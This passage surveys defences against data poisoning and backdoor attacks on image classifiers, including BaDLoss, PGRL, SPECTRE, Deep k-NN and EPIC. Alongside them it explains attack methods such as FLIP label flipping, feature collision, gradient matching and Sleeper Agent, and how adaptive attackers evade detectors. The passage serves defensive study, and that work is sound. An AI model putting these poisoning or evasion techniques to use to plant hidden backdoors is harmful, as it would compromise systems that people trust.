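Zhao and Wressnegger credit part of HARVEY's success to using reverse cross-entropy as the score. For any one network, though, ordinary and reverse cross-entropy both fall as the probability of the recorded label rises, so they rank the samples in the same order. The comparison used different thresholds for the two scores. The threshold for ordinary cross-entropy was 5.0, which marks a sample as suspect if its label has a probability above 0.7%, while the threshold for reverse cross-entropy corresponded to a probability of 50%. The lower probability threshold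 removes more clean samples, which could explain why clean accuracy in the BadNets test was 89.9% with ordinary cross-entropy, compared with 93.3% with reverse cross-entropy. The practical advantage of reverse cross-entropy is its fixed range, which makes the midpoint a reasonable threshold for any dataset.

HARVEY relies on the poison being in the first low-loss half. An adaptive attacker might try to fill that half with something easier to learn, so Zhao and Wressnegger replaced part of the clean data with many copies of one clean picture. The split became less precise and clean accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3%, but the attack success rate never exceeded 2.6%. The copies gave the reference model a second easy pattern but did not make the trigger harder to learn.

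### The whole history of the loss

ABL and HARVEY rely on poisoned samples being learned first, but *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that they were learned faster than clean ones in some attacks and more slowly in others. In the Narcissus attack, poisoned samples had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards.

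Their method, BaDLoss, therefore looks for unusual loss histories in either direction. It records every sample's loss after each epoch of a short training run and compares the sequence with those of 250 verified clean samples. The score is based on the distances to the 50 most similar clean histories:

S(i) = Σ ln(‖sᵢ − g‖ + ε)

Here sᵢ is the sample's loss history, the sum runs over the 50 clean histories g, and ε is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero.

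Suppose a typical clean history is (2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3). A poisoned sample that the network learns almost at once might have the history (0.4, 0, 0, 0), and one that it learns slowly might have (2.3, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8). Their distances from the clean history are 2.1 and 2.3, so both get high scores. A rule that flags only high losses or only low losses would miss one of them. BaDLoss removes the 40% of samples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

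Alex and colleagues also tested several backdoors in one dataset, because more than one attacker may poison data taken from the web. They planted seven in CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the dataset. The network learned all seven, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The presence of other backdoors can also make an attack more effective. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, an attack with a one-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time on its own and over 90% of the time alongside the others.

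When several attacks were used at once, the average attack success rate with BaDLoss was 8.0% on CIFAR-10, 10.3% on GTSRB and 19.2% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With the other defences, it averaged 63%, 75% and 42%. On the full ImageNet, where only 0.28% of the images were poisoned, BaDLoss lowered the average from 88.6% to 15.6%.

In achieving these results, BaDLoss also discards at least a third of the clean data in CIFAR-10, since at most about 4,000 of the 20,000 pictures it removes are poisoned. In tests with one attack at a time, its average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.1%, compared with 91.9% without a defence. It also did badly against single attacks on GTSRB, where the average attack success rate was 32.7%, compared with 9.7% for Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs the trigger.

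An attacker can also choose what share of the training data to poison. Alex and colleagues found that the network learns a random-noise version of Blend unusually slowly when this share is low and unusually fast when it is high. At some share in between, the poisoned samples' loss histories may look much like those of clean samples, and the researchers warn that BaDLoss may then fail.

Telltale, the method Gao, Peng and colleagues propose in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, doesn't need verified samples. It uses only the part of the loss history after the network has converged, where they found larger relative differences between clean and poisoned samples. The histories still overlap, so Telltale converts each into a spectrum, which measures how strongly the loss varies at low and high frequencies. It then groups the spectra with DBSCAN, which forms clusters wherever points are dense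 and leaves the rest as outliers. DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, so Telltale can find a single group if the dataset is clean.

Telltale found at least 95.5% of the poisoned samples in every test and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of the clean ones. At those rates, in a dataset of 50,000 samples with 500 poisoned, it would find about 478 of the poisoned samples and discard about 300 clean ones, far fewer than BaDLoss discards. The method also works on audio, text and regression (predicting a number instead of a class), because almost any task has a loss.

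### When the network learns clean samples first

An attacker can reverse the order of the losses with cover samples, which have the trigger but keep their correct labels. Suppose the attacker in the first example labels half of the 278 stickered trucks "deer" and leaves the other half labelled "truck". The sticker no longer determines the label. If the network can't distinguish the two halves, its best prediction for both is a probability of 0.5 for "deer", so the poisoned trucks have a loss of 0.69. Once the network predicts "truck" with probability 0.95 for ordinary trucks, their loss is 0.05. ABL would then isolate ordinary trucks and leave the poisoned ones in the training data.

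*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three attacks. Pattern puts a visible patch in the corner of the picture and changes the label. AdapBlend also changes labels, but it adds cover samples and uses a different version of the trigger at test time than in training. Freq adds a high-frequency disturbance to pictures of the target class without changing their labels.

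The table shows the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 samples that each method flagged when 5% or 0.3% of the training set was poisoned. ABL flags 5% of the dataset, while ASD and DBD each flag about half, so flagging at random would catch 5% of the poisoned samples for ABL and about 50% for the other two. The last three rows show a new method, PGRL, and each of its two parts alone.

| Method | Pattern, 5% | Pattern, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
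|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 1 |
| ASD | 100 | 12 | 39 | 33 | 91 | 62 |
| DBD | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 30 | 64 |
| Label check only | 1 | 5 | 98 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature distance only | 98 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 91 | 97 |
| PGRL | 99 | 100 | 96 | 86 | 93 | 93 |

Against AdapBlend, ABL found none of the poisoned samples. ASD also did worse than random choice, even with verified samples. DBD, which learns its features without labels, found nearly all the poisoned samples. It did worst against Freq, where the labels are correct and so give little evidence of poisoning.

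The Pattern results are also evidence against the argument that a successful attack has to be easy to learn. With 0.3% poison, about 150 pictures, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time without a defence. ABL found only 2% of the poisoned samples, so the network must have learned most of them later than the easiest clean ones. An attacker can therefore avoid ABL by using less poison, with almost no loss in attack success. Cover samples reduce attack success more. AdapBlend, which uses them, succeeded 82% of the time with 5% poison and 51% of the time with 0.3%.

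Guo and colleagues compared PGRL with eight defences, including ABL, ASD, DBD and CBD. Against each of the eight, at least one of the three attacks had a success rate above 60%. HARVEY wasn't among them, and Zhao and Wressnegger didn't test HARVEY against AdapBlend. Since HARVEY also starts from the samples with the lowest loss, cover samples are an obvious way to attack it.

### Checking labels and distances together

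PGRL combines a check for each order of learning. Like ASD, it needs ten verified samples per class, and it trains on these alone for the first five epochs.

The first check compares each sample's features with the average features of the verified samples in each class. If the closest class isn't the sample's recorded class, PGRL leaves the sample out of that training step. This works against AdapBlend because the network learns real classes before the backdoor, so the features of a poisoned truck labelled "deer" still resemble those of a truck. It fails against Pattern at 5% because the network quickly learns to give the patched trucks features similar to those of deer.

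Early in training, the features of all the samples may lie closest to the same class, and the network would then train on that class alone. PGRL prevents this by assigning roughly equal numbers of samples to every class in each batch. Without this constraint, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 16% and the attack success rate rose from 1% to 99%.

The second check measures how close a sample is to the nearest verified sample with the same recorded label. PGRL first compresses the features to ten dimensions, because distances become less informative in high dimensions. It then converts the distance into a closeness q, which is higher for closer samples, and gives the sample a weight:

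- w = 1 if q > τ
- w = 2(q − q_min)/(τ − q_min) − 1 otherwise

Here q_min is the lowest closeness in the dataset, and τ is set so that 90% of samples get a weight of 1. A sample halfway between q_min and τ gets a weight of 0 and has no effect on training. Samples with a lower closeness get a negative weight, so training raises their loss and the network unlearns them. Once the network misclassifies such a sample, its weight becomes 0 and the unlearning stops.

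This check works when the network has learned the trigger, because poisoned samples then form a separate group far from the verified ones. Guo and colleagues say cover samples defeat the check by mixing the groups, but the table supports this only at a 0.3% poisoning rate. At 5%, the feature distance alone found 99% of the AdapBlend samples.

With both checks, clean accuracy was above 90% and the attack success rate was below 2% in all tests with these three attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. PGRL also kept the attack success rate at 2% or less against four other attacks, one of which hides an ultrasonic tone in speech recordings. Training took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 without a defence. With one verified sample per class instead of ten, the attack success rate against Pattern stayed at 1%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 87% because PGRL unlearned more clean samples.

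PGRL's weakest detection result on CIFAR-10 was 86%, for AdapBlend with 0.3% poison. It missed about 20 of the 150 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged about 1,000 clean ones. The missed samples were too few to plant the backdoor, although 50 poisoned samples were sometimes enough in the tests by Li and colleagues.

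## Backdoors made by changing labels alone

FLIP, a label-only backdoor attack, needs only 1,500 wrong labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 to make a network classify nearly all truck images containing the trigger as deer. For a label-noise method, the poisoned training set resembles ordinary data with 3% of its labels wrong, a third of the error rate in the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N. Label-noise methods should detect this kind of poison if they can detect any, because every poisoned sample is an unaltered image with a wrong label.

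### How labels can teach a trigger

Training pictures affect a network only through the weight updates they cause. A backdoor normally comes from updates on triggered trucks labelled "deer". If clean pictures with some wrong labels cause nearly the same updates, the network learns the same backdoor. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* describes how an attacker finds such labels:

1. The attacker trains a network on an ordinary backdoored dataset and saves its weights at many points during the first 20 epochs.
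2. Starting from saved weights, the attacker compares two updates. One uses a batch that includes triggered trucks. The other uses the same batch without the triggers, and with labels that can divide their weight between classes. The attacker adjusts these labels to bring the second update closer to the first.
3. The attacker ranks the pictures by how strongly the adjusted label favours a wrong class over the right one, then flips the top 1,500 labels.

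The second step minimises the mismatch

L = ‖θ₁ − φ₁‖² / ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ are the saved weights, θ₁ the weights after the triggered batch and φ₁ the weights after the trigger-free one. If the first update moves two weights by (3, 4) and the second moves them by (3, 3), the mismatch is 1/25, or 0.04.

The table compares FLIP with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer. The trigger is a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. The figures are percentages.

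| Labels flipped | Attack success, FLIP | Attack success, random trucks | Clean accuracy, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | | 92.4 |
| 150 | 12.4 | | 92.3 |
| 300 | 54.9 | | 92.1 |
| 500 | 87.2 | 7.7 | 91.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 | 16.2 | 90.7 |
| 1,500 | 99.8 | 23.0 | 89.9 |

Random flips reach a 94.9% attack success rate only when the attacker relabels all 5,000 trucks, which lowers clean accuracy to 83.0%. FLIP's strength therefore comes from which pictures it relabels. It also depends on the trigger, since 1,500 flips gave a success rate of only 29.9% when the trigger was three altered pixels.

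The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the defender will train. Labels designed for a 32-layer network gave a 98.0% success rate on an 18-layer one. Access to the data matters more. An attacker who had seen a random 60% of the training pictures reached 92.4%, but one who had seen 20% reached 21.8%. The success rate also dropped to 40.2% when the defender trained only the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer.

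Like FLIP, the attack in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) changes only labels. The attacker relabels a chosen subset of pictures as the target class. At test time, the attacker activates the backdoor with either a slightly altered picture or an unaltered one that triggers it naturally. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi warn that when labels come from automatic rules instead of annotators, an attacker could poison those rules.

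### The same checks on different features

Dey and Islam tested whether standard label checks can find the labels that FLIP flips. They ran the same checks on the same labels, using features from four different networks. Two were 32-layer networks of the same design, one trained on the flipped labels and the other on clean ones. The other two were small and large versions of DINOv2, a public vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled web images, and were used as frozen encoders.

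In the dog-to-cat attack, the attacker wants the network to classify triggered dogs as cats. The neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, barely better than a random ranking. Its AUROC was 0.967 on the small frozen encoder's features and 0.995 on the features of the network trained on clean labels. The next table gives AUPRC, for which a random ranking scores 0.03. The prototype check is the version that drops the furthest 20% of each class before averaging.

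| Check | Attack | Poisoned network | Small frozen encoder | Large frozen encoder | Clean-label network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Neighbours | Dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Prototypes | Truck to deer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Prototypes | Dog to cat | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

As with accidental errors, training moves the features of a dog labelled "cat" close to those of other pictures labelled "cat", so the neighbour check finds no disagreement. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* shows the features of flipped samples starting to merge with those of the target class. In a frozen encoder, the dog stays near other dogs, most of which are still labelled "dog", so its label disagrees with theirs.

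The network trained on clean labels is only a control, since a defender who had clean labels would have nothing to check. Its features are excellent for finding label errors, which shows that this type of network can learn good features and that training on the flipped labels makes them worse.

The frozen encoder separates CIFAR-10's classes because of its pretraining, without using the dataset's labels. A vote among nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Dey and Islam warn that the encoder might not group medical scans or satellite images by class at all, but they did not test it on such data.

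Computing the small encoder's features took 278 seconds, compared with 3,372 seconds to train the 32-layer network. Checking the labels and then training therefore takes about 8% longer than training alone. A check that uses a poisoned network's features doubles the training time, because the defender must train both before and after the check.

### The loss of the poisoned network

The poisoned network's loss ranked the flips better than its features did, but much worse than the frozen encoder did. The loss had an AUROC of 0.893 for truck to deer and 0.757 for dog to cat. To catch 90% of the flips by deleting the samples with the highest loss, a defender would also delete 14,382 clean pictures for truck to deer and 29,393 for dog to cat, the latter more than half the dataset. With the prototype check on the frozen encoder, the defender would delete 69 and 2,082 clean pictures, respectively.

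These figures are stronger evidence against using a finished model's loss than against the small-loss rule. Dey and Islam appear to have measured the loss after all 200 epochs, well into memorisation. An early checkpoint might separate the flips better. The truck-to-deer attack flips the labels of 1,297 of the 5,000 trucks, so about 74% of trucks keep the right label. The right labels should have lower loss than the flipped ones early in training, unless the flips are concentrated in small clusters, as in BadLabel. Dey and Islam didn't test this, and they didn't run Co-teaching or DivideMix.

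### Looking for a hidden group within a class

Three older defences train a network on the suspect data and look for an unusual group of features among the samples that share a label. They don't check whether each label fits its picture.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, find the direction v along which the features of a class vary most. A sample with features h, in a class with average features μ, gets the score

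τ = ((h − μ) · v)²

The defender deletes the samples with the highest scores and retrains. The method works if the poisoned samples are far enough from the clean ones to determine v. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups when the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. For the proof to apply, the averages must be 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and 24.5σ apart if only 1% is.

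*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduces activation clustering, which divides each class into two clusters using the outputs of the last hidden layer. Clean classes tended to divide about equally in their experiments, so a cluster much smaller than the other is suspect.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects a weakness of spectral signatures, which rely on the direction of greatest variation even though it may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisoned 5% of the class is shifted by 5 in the second. The variance is 100 in the first direction and about 2.2 in the second, so spectral signatures use the first and miss the shift.

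SPECTRE reduces the features to a small number of dimensions, estimates the mean and spread of the clean samples with methods that tolerate outliers, and rescales the features so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 2.2, and the shift now stands out. The score for rescaled features h is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

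where Σ is the covariance of all the rescaled samples and ‖Σ‖ its largest eigenvalue. With α = 0, every direction counts equally, and with a very large α only the widest one counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the second direction in the example about 55 times the weight of the first. In a test with 250 triggered pictures, the attack success rate was 88.0% after spectral signatures and 0.1% after SPECTRE.

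*Label Poisoning is All You Need* tested defenses against the FLIP attack with 1,500 flipped labels. The attack success rate was 86.3% after activation clustering and 79.4% after spectral signatures. SPECTRE lowered it to 1.7%, with a clean accuracy of 91.5%, and the paper recommends SPECTRE to practitioners.

A frozen encoder doesn't help these methods. Within the samples labelled "cat", activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on the frozen encoder's. The flipped dogs probably formed their own group in the poisoned network's features. Clustering can detect such a group, but a neighbour check can't, because the neighbours' labels all match. The frozen encoder learned nothing from the flipped labels, so they couldn't have caused it to group those dogs together.

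### The cost in clean pictures

Dey and Islam compared how many clean pictures each method deletes to catch at least 90% of the flipped labels. SPECTRE, activation clustering and spectral signatures deleted the same share of every class.

| Method | Features or score from | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Frozen encoder | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | Poisoned network | 8,555 | Not reached |
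| Activation clustering | Poisoned network | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned network | 11,145 | Not reached |
| Loss | Poisoned network | 14,382 | 29,393 |

In the two cases marked "not reached", deleting half of every class caught 85% of the flips with SPECTRE and 76% with spectral signatures.

The figure of 69 is lower than a real defender could expect, because stopping at exactly 90% requires knowing which labels are wrong. For the retraining tests, Dey and Islam set the number of deletions to the number of samples whose neighbours mostly have other labels, which anyone can count. This gave 2,981 deletions for truck to deer, of which at least 1,481 must be clean pictures.

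The comparison also puts SPECTRE at a disadvantage. In the published method, the defender identifies the target class and then deletes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples from that class alone, which would be 2,250 pictures here instead of 10,000. When Dey and Islam gave SPECTRE the target class in the dog-to-cat attack, it caught 83% of the flips and deleted 1,739 clean pictures, which is roughly as good as the prototype check. They object that no defender has this information, but Hayase and colleagues include a procedure for finding the target class. It needs an estimate of the poisoned share, and it was right for every attack they tried that had a success rate above 33%. Deleting from one class could not catch 90% of the flips in the truck-to-deer attack, because only 1,209 of the 1,500 flipped labels are "deer".

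### Retraining on what is left

Dey and Islam then trained new networks on the remaining data, three times for each case. SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class. Accuracy and attack success are percentages.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Truck to deer | Prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
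| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to cat | Prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

The prototype check removes the truck-to-deer backdoor and restores accuracy to nearly the 92.6% reached by training on clean labels. After the check, the dog-to-cat attack still succeeds about 18 percentage points more often than the 6.1% measured on a network trained on clean labels.

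Some dogs look enough like cats that the label "cat" would seem plausible. To measure this, Dey and Islam counted the pictures in each attacked class whose new label would match the labels of at least half their neighbours. They found 265 such pictures when dogs were relabelled as cats, and none when trucks were relabelled as deer. The counts were 72 for automobile to truck and 82 for cat to dog, and after the prototype check these two attacks had success rates of 24.6% and 24.4%.

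So three quite different counts had almost the same outcome, and only a count of zero came with full protection. The full-protection result comes from a single attack, although 29 of the 90 possible pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 have a count of zero. Computing the count also requires clean labels, so a defender can't do it for a suspect dataset.

All these results come from one dataset, one network design, one trigger and four pairs of classes, always with 3% of labels flipped. Dey and Islam also tried a small patch in one corner as the trigger, but that attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time even with no defence, so it was too weak to test one on.

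The only treatment they tested for suspect samples was deletion. Semi-supervised training might do better against FLIP than against a backdoor with altered pictures, because FLIP doesn't add a trigger to the pictures that this training keeps.

### Why a better detector can leave a worse model

To compare the checks fairly, Dey and Islam made each one delete 2,728 pictures in the dog-to-cat attack. All the checks used the frozen encoder. The second neighbour check measures how similar the neighbours are instead of only counting them.

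| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour count | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6 |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9 |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0 |
| Prototypes, furthest 20% dropped | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7 |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3 |

The prototype checks give the best protection in the table despite having the lowest AUROC. A defender who chose by AUROC would prefer confident learning to either of them, and the attack success rate would be more than twice as high. The defender deletes only the top 5.5% of the ranking, which is the part that most affects AUPRC, and AUPRC separates the prototype checks from the other methods.

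AUPRC doesn't predict small differences in backdoor strength. Neighbour similarity has a higher AUPRC than the neighbour count but leaves a slightly stronger backdoor, both in this attack and in truck to deer, where the rates are 11.4% and 8.6%. Dropping the furthest samples from the prototypes also raises AUPRC and leaves a slightly stronger backdoor. These gaps are about three points, and repeated training runs with the last prototype check varied by 2.5 points, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

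The number of flips that remain partly explains the attack's success rate. In the truck-to-deer attack, the neighbour count catches 91.3% of the flips and leaves about 130. The attack then succeeds 8.6% of the time, close to the 12.4% that FLIP achieves with 150 flips in the first table. That table also shows that a moderately good detector may achieve little. Cutting the flips from 1,500 to 1,000 hardly weakens the attack, but cutting them from 500 to 150 lowers its success rate from 87% to 12%.

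### An attacker who plans for the check

The prototype check worked best against ordinary FLIP but was the first to fail when the attacker knew about it. Dey and Islam simulated an adaptive attacker who flips only labels that the defender's check would accept. In the dog-to-cat attack, the prototype check found almost none of the flips chosen to evade it, while the coarser neighbour count found more than half of them. The neighbour count is also harder to evade, because far fewer flips can pass it.

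The backdoor lost most of its strength when the attacker designed it to evade the defender's check. After the defender deleted 5% of the data, attack success was between 14% and 24%, only four or five points lower than before the deletion. The defender did not reliably do better by using a check the attacker had not planned for.

In one of these comparisons, one check caught 45% of the flips and another caught 28%, but the difference in how well they protected the model was within the variation between runs. Dey and Islam conclude that beyond some point, catching and deleting more flips no longer lowers attack success. The evidence for this is thin, because the attack was so weak that one defence could hardly outperform another. Their attacker could also choose only which labels to flip, and kept the wrong classes that FLIP had already assigned. An attacker who redesigned the labels to evade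 the check might keep more of the backdoor.

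## Poisons whose labels are correct

The FLIP attack leaves 1,500 labels that disagree with their pictures. Clean-label poisons leave none that a person could see.

To change what the model does, a slightly altered picture of a frog, still labelled "frog", often has to resemble something other than a frog in the network's features or gradients. A defender can look for this mismatch with the label.

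### Attacks on one chosen picture

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular picture of an airplane, the target, as a frog. Feature collision, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, starts from an ordinary frog x_b and searches for a picture x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

where φ gives the network's features, x_t is the target and β is a constant. The first term moves the features towards those of the airplane, and the second keeps the pixels close to those of the frog. When the victim trains a classifier on the result, the boundary shifts to put the altered frog on the frog side, and the target next to it ends up there too.

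*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) explains that this fails when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, because the two pictures may have quite different features in that network. An earlier attack, convex polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons instead. If a linear classifier assigns all of them to "frog", it must also assign every point between them to "frog". But the search's objective doesn't improve any further once the target is inside the group, so the target tends to end up near the edge.

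Bullseye polytope alters k pictures so that the average of their features matches the target's features in several substitute networks, which puts the target in the middle of the poisons. If two poisons lie at 1 and 3 along some direction, a target at 2 can shift by almost 1 either way in the victim's network and still lie between them, but a target at 1.1 can shift by only 0.1 towards the nearer poison. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, bullseye polytope raised the success rate by 26.75% on average over convex polytope, and it ran 12 times faster.

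These attacks work best when the victim adapts a pretrained network. Gradient matching also works when the victim trains from scratch. Like FLIP, it works by imitating weight updates. The attacker alters P frogs by small amounts δᵢ so that their average gradient resembles the gradient of the target with the label "frog":

(1/P) Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, frog) ≈ ∇L(x_t, frog)

Aghakhani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, while every other attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. Researchers usually let each pixel change by at most 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as ε.

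### Clean-label backdoors

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. The network can recognise most of these pictures without the trigger, so learning the trigger lowers the loss very little, and a weak one may have no effect.

Narcissus poisons correctly labelled samples with a trigger that acts as a very strong feature of the target class. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker trains a substitute network on public data plus pictures of the target class, then searches for a perturbation that drives inputs strongly towards that class. The attacker needs no other part of the victim's training set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that poisoning 0.05% of Tiny ImageNet is enough for the attack to work.

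Wicked Oddities keeps an ordinary trigger and selects the target-class pictures that contribute most to the attack. Sleeper Agent uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training pictures.

### What the loss can see

Zeng and colleagues tested several rules for choosing clean data on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class poisoned. They used each rule to select the 100 pictures in that class that ranked as cleanest. The table shows how many of the 100 were poisoned, so lower is better.

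| Rule | Narcissus | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 10 |
| Closest to the class average, in pixels | 10 | 10 |
| Highest loss in the first five epochs | 18 | 8 |
| Self-influence | 12 | 8 |
| Spectral signatures | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to a class picture reconstructed from the network | 100 | 27 |

The loss rule assumes, as ABL does, that the network learns poisoned samples first, so it treats samples with a high early loss as clean. Against Narcissus, it chose nearly twice as many poisoned pictures as random selection did. Alex and colleagues found that Narcissus poisons have a higher loss than clean samples only at first, so reversing the rule wouldn't solve the problem.

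The last rule reconstructs a typical picture of each class from the trained network. It did worst, probably because its reconstruction of the target class contained the Narcissus pattern.

Gradient matching poisons don't stand out by their loss either. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed by itself. When the network was trained from scratch, only 8% of the 500 poisons were in this group. These effective poisons could lie inside either class or near the boundary, depending on the stage of training. Dropping the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed many clean pictures and did not eliminate the effective poisons.

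ABL, a defence that isolates the samples with the lowest losses, also did badly. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) report in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* that the Sleeper Agent attack succeeded 83% of the time without a defence and 67% of the time against ABL. ABL also lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 81.3%.

### Voting among neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, remove a sample if its label isn't the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. The same check can find label errors, but here it catches a poisoned frog image whose label is correct, because the attacker has moved the image's features close to those of airplanes.

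The vote fails if k is too small. Suppose five poisoned frogs surround one airplane. With k = 3, a poison's neighbours may all be other poisons labelled "frog". With k = 50, at most four neighbours are poisons, and most of the rest are airplanes. Any k above twice the number of poisons should be enough. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of samples per class. If the target's class has few samples, the poisons could outnumber the clean neighbours, so the defender should first copy samples from that class until all classes are the same size.

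Deep k-NN found 799 of 800 feature collision poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean pictures. It found all 510 convex polytope poisons and removed 4.3% of the clean pictures. Neither attack succeeded afterwards.

The test conditions favoured the defence. Peri and colleagues computed the features with networks they had trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. In the convex polytope test, they used 48,000 clean pictures to check a training set of 500. A defender with that much clean data from the same source has little need for the suspect pictures.

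Aghakhani and colleagues describe two ways to defeat the vote. The attacker can add more poisons than there are samples in the target's true class, or choose a target that belongs to none of the training classes, such as an unfamiliar object that the attacker wants the network to accept. In the second case, the target has no large group of clean neighbours with a shared label to outvote the poisons.

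Gradient matching is even harder to defend against, because its poisons don't need to lie among samples of another class. When Liu and colleagues trained networks from scratch with ε = 16, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with or without Deep k-NN.

### Features learned without labels

DBD uses features learned without labels. This breaks the link between a trigger and a false label, but it can't be relied on to break a link that is present in the images themselves.

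Suppose a clean-label attack adds a trigger to 500 pictures of deer. If the trigger survives SimCLR's alterations, both the trigger and the shapes of the deer help the network match the copies of each picture. Because the network learns both from the same pictures, it may give them overlapping features. A truck with the trigger may then have features close to those of deer at test time, and a classifier trained on correct labels would classify it as a deer.

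This may be why DBD did worst against Freq, the clean-label attack in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

An encoder trained on unrelated pictures hasn't learned the link between the trigger and the label. But a picture of a deer with a faint trigger usually still has the features of a deer, so its nearest neighbours in feature space have the same label. Such an encoder can help find poisoned samples only if the alteration changes their features recognisably.

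### Dropping samples with isolated gradients

EPIC, a method by Yang and colleagues, looks for samples whose gradients differ from those of the rest of their class. An effective poison has to produce a gradient similar to the target's, so its gradient differs from those of clean samples in its class. For part of training, the poisons' gradients also differ from one another, because each poison starts from a different image and its gradient approaches the target's by a different path.

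The method trains normally for 10 to 30 epochs and then repeats these steps every few epochs:

1. For every sample, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is cheap and captures most of the variation between full gradients.
2. In each class, it selects a set of medoids, real samples chosen so that every sample has a similar one nearby. They make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.
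3. It assigns every sample to the nearest medoid in its class and drops any medoid that has no sample except itself.

Against gradient matching with ε = 8, EPIC with 10% medoids lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 2.3% and clean accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. With 30% medoids, attack success was 0.7% and clean accuracy 87.1%. When only the last layer was trainable, EPIC lowered bullseye polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% without any loss of accuracy. It did less well against Sleeper Agent, which still succeeded 11.6% of the time.

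An attacker who knows about EPIC would have to create effective poisons with similar gradients, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that searching for such poisons would take an impractical amount of computation and that the attack would be weaker, but they didn't test this.

The same three researchers later proposed keeping all the samples and damaging the poisons. Their friendly noise method perturbs each picture as much as possible while leaving the network's prediction almost unchanged, and adds new random noise at every training step. An effective poison depends on precise pixel values, so these changes can disable it. Against gradient matching with ε = 16, friendly noise and EPIC both lowered attack success to 0%, with clean accuracies of 91.5% and 90.0%. Uniform random noise alone also lowered it to 0%, with a clean accuracy of 91.6%, so the optimised perturbation may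 be unnecessary when the random noise is uniform.

Friendly noise isn't always the better defense. When the victim trained only the last layer, bullseye polytope still succeeded 35% of the time against friendly noise, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. Sleeper Agent succeeded 9% of the time against EPIC with 20% medoids and 22% of the time against friendly noise, though friendly noise had the higher accuracy.

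### Poison in the verified set

Many defences compare the training data with a verified set. If the attack is hard to see, some poison may pass verification, as in the tests where four poisoned samples out of 100 defeated ASD. Zeng and colleagues tested five other defences against visible triggers or random label flips.

| Defence and measure | Poisoned samples added | Result with clean set | Result with contaminated set |
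|---|---|---|---|
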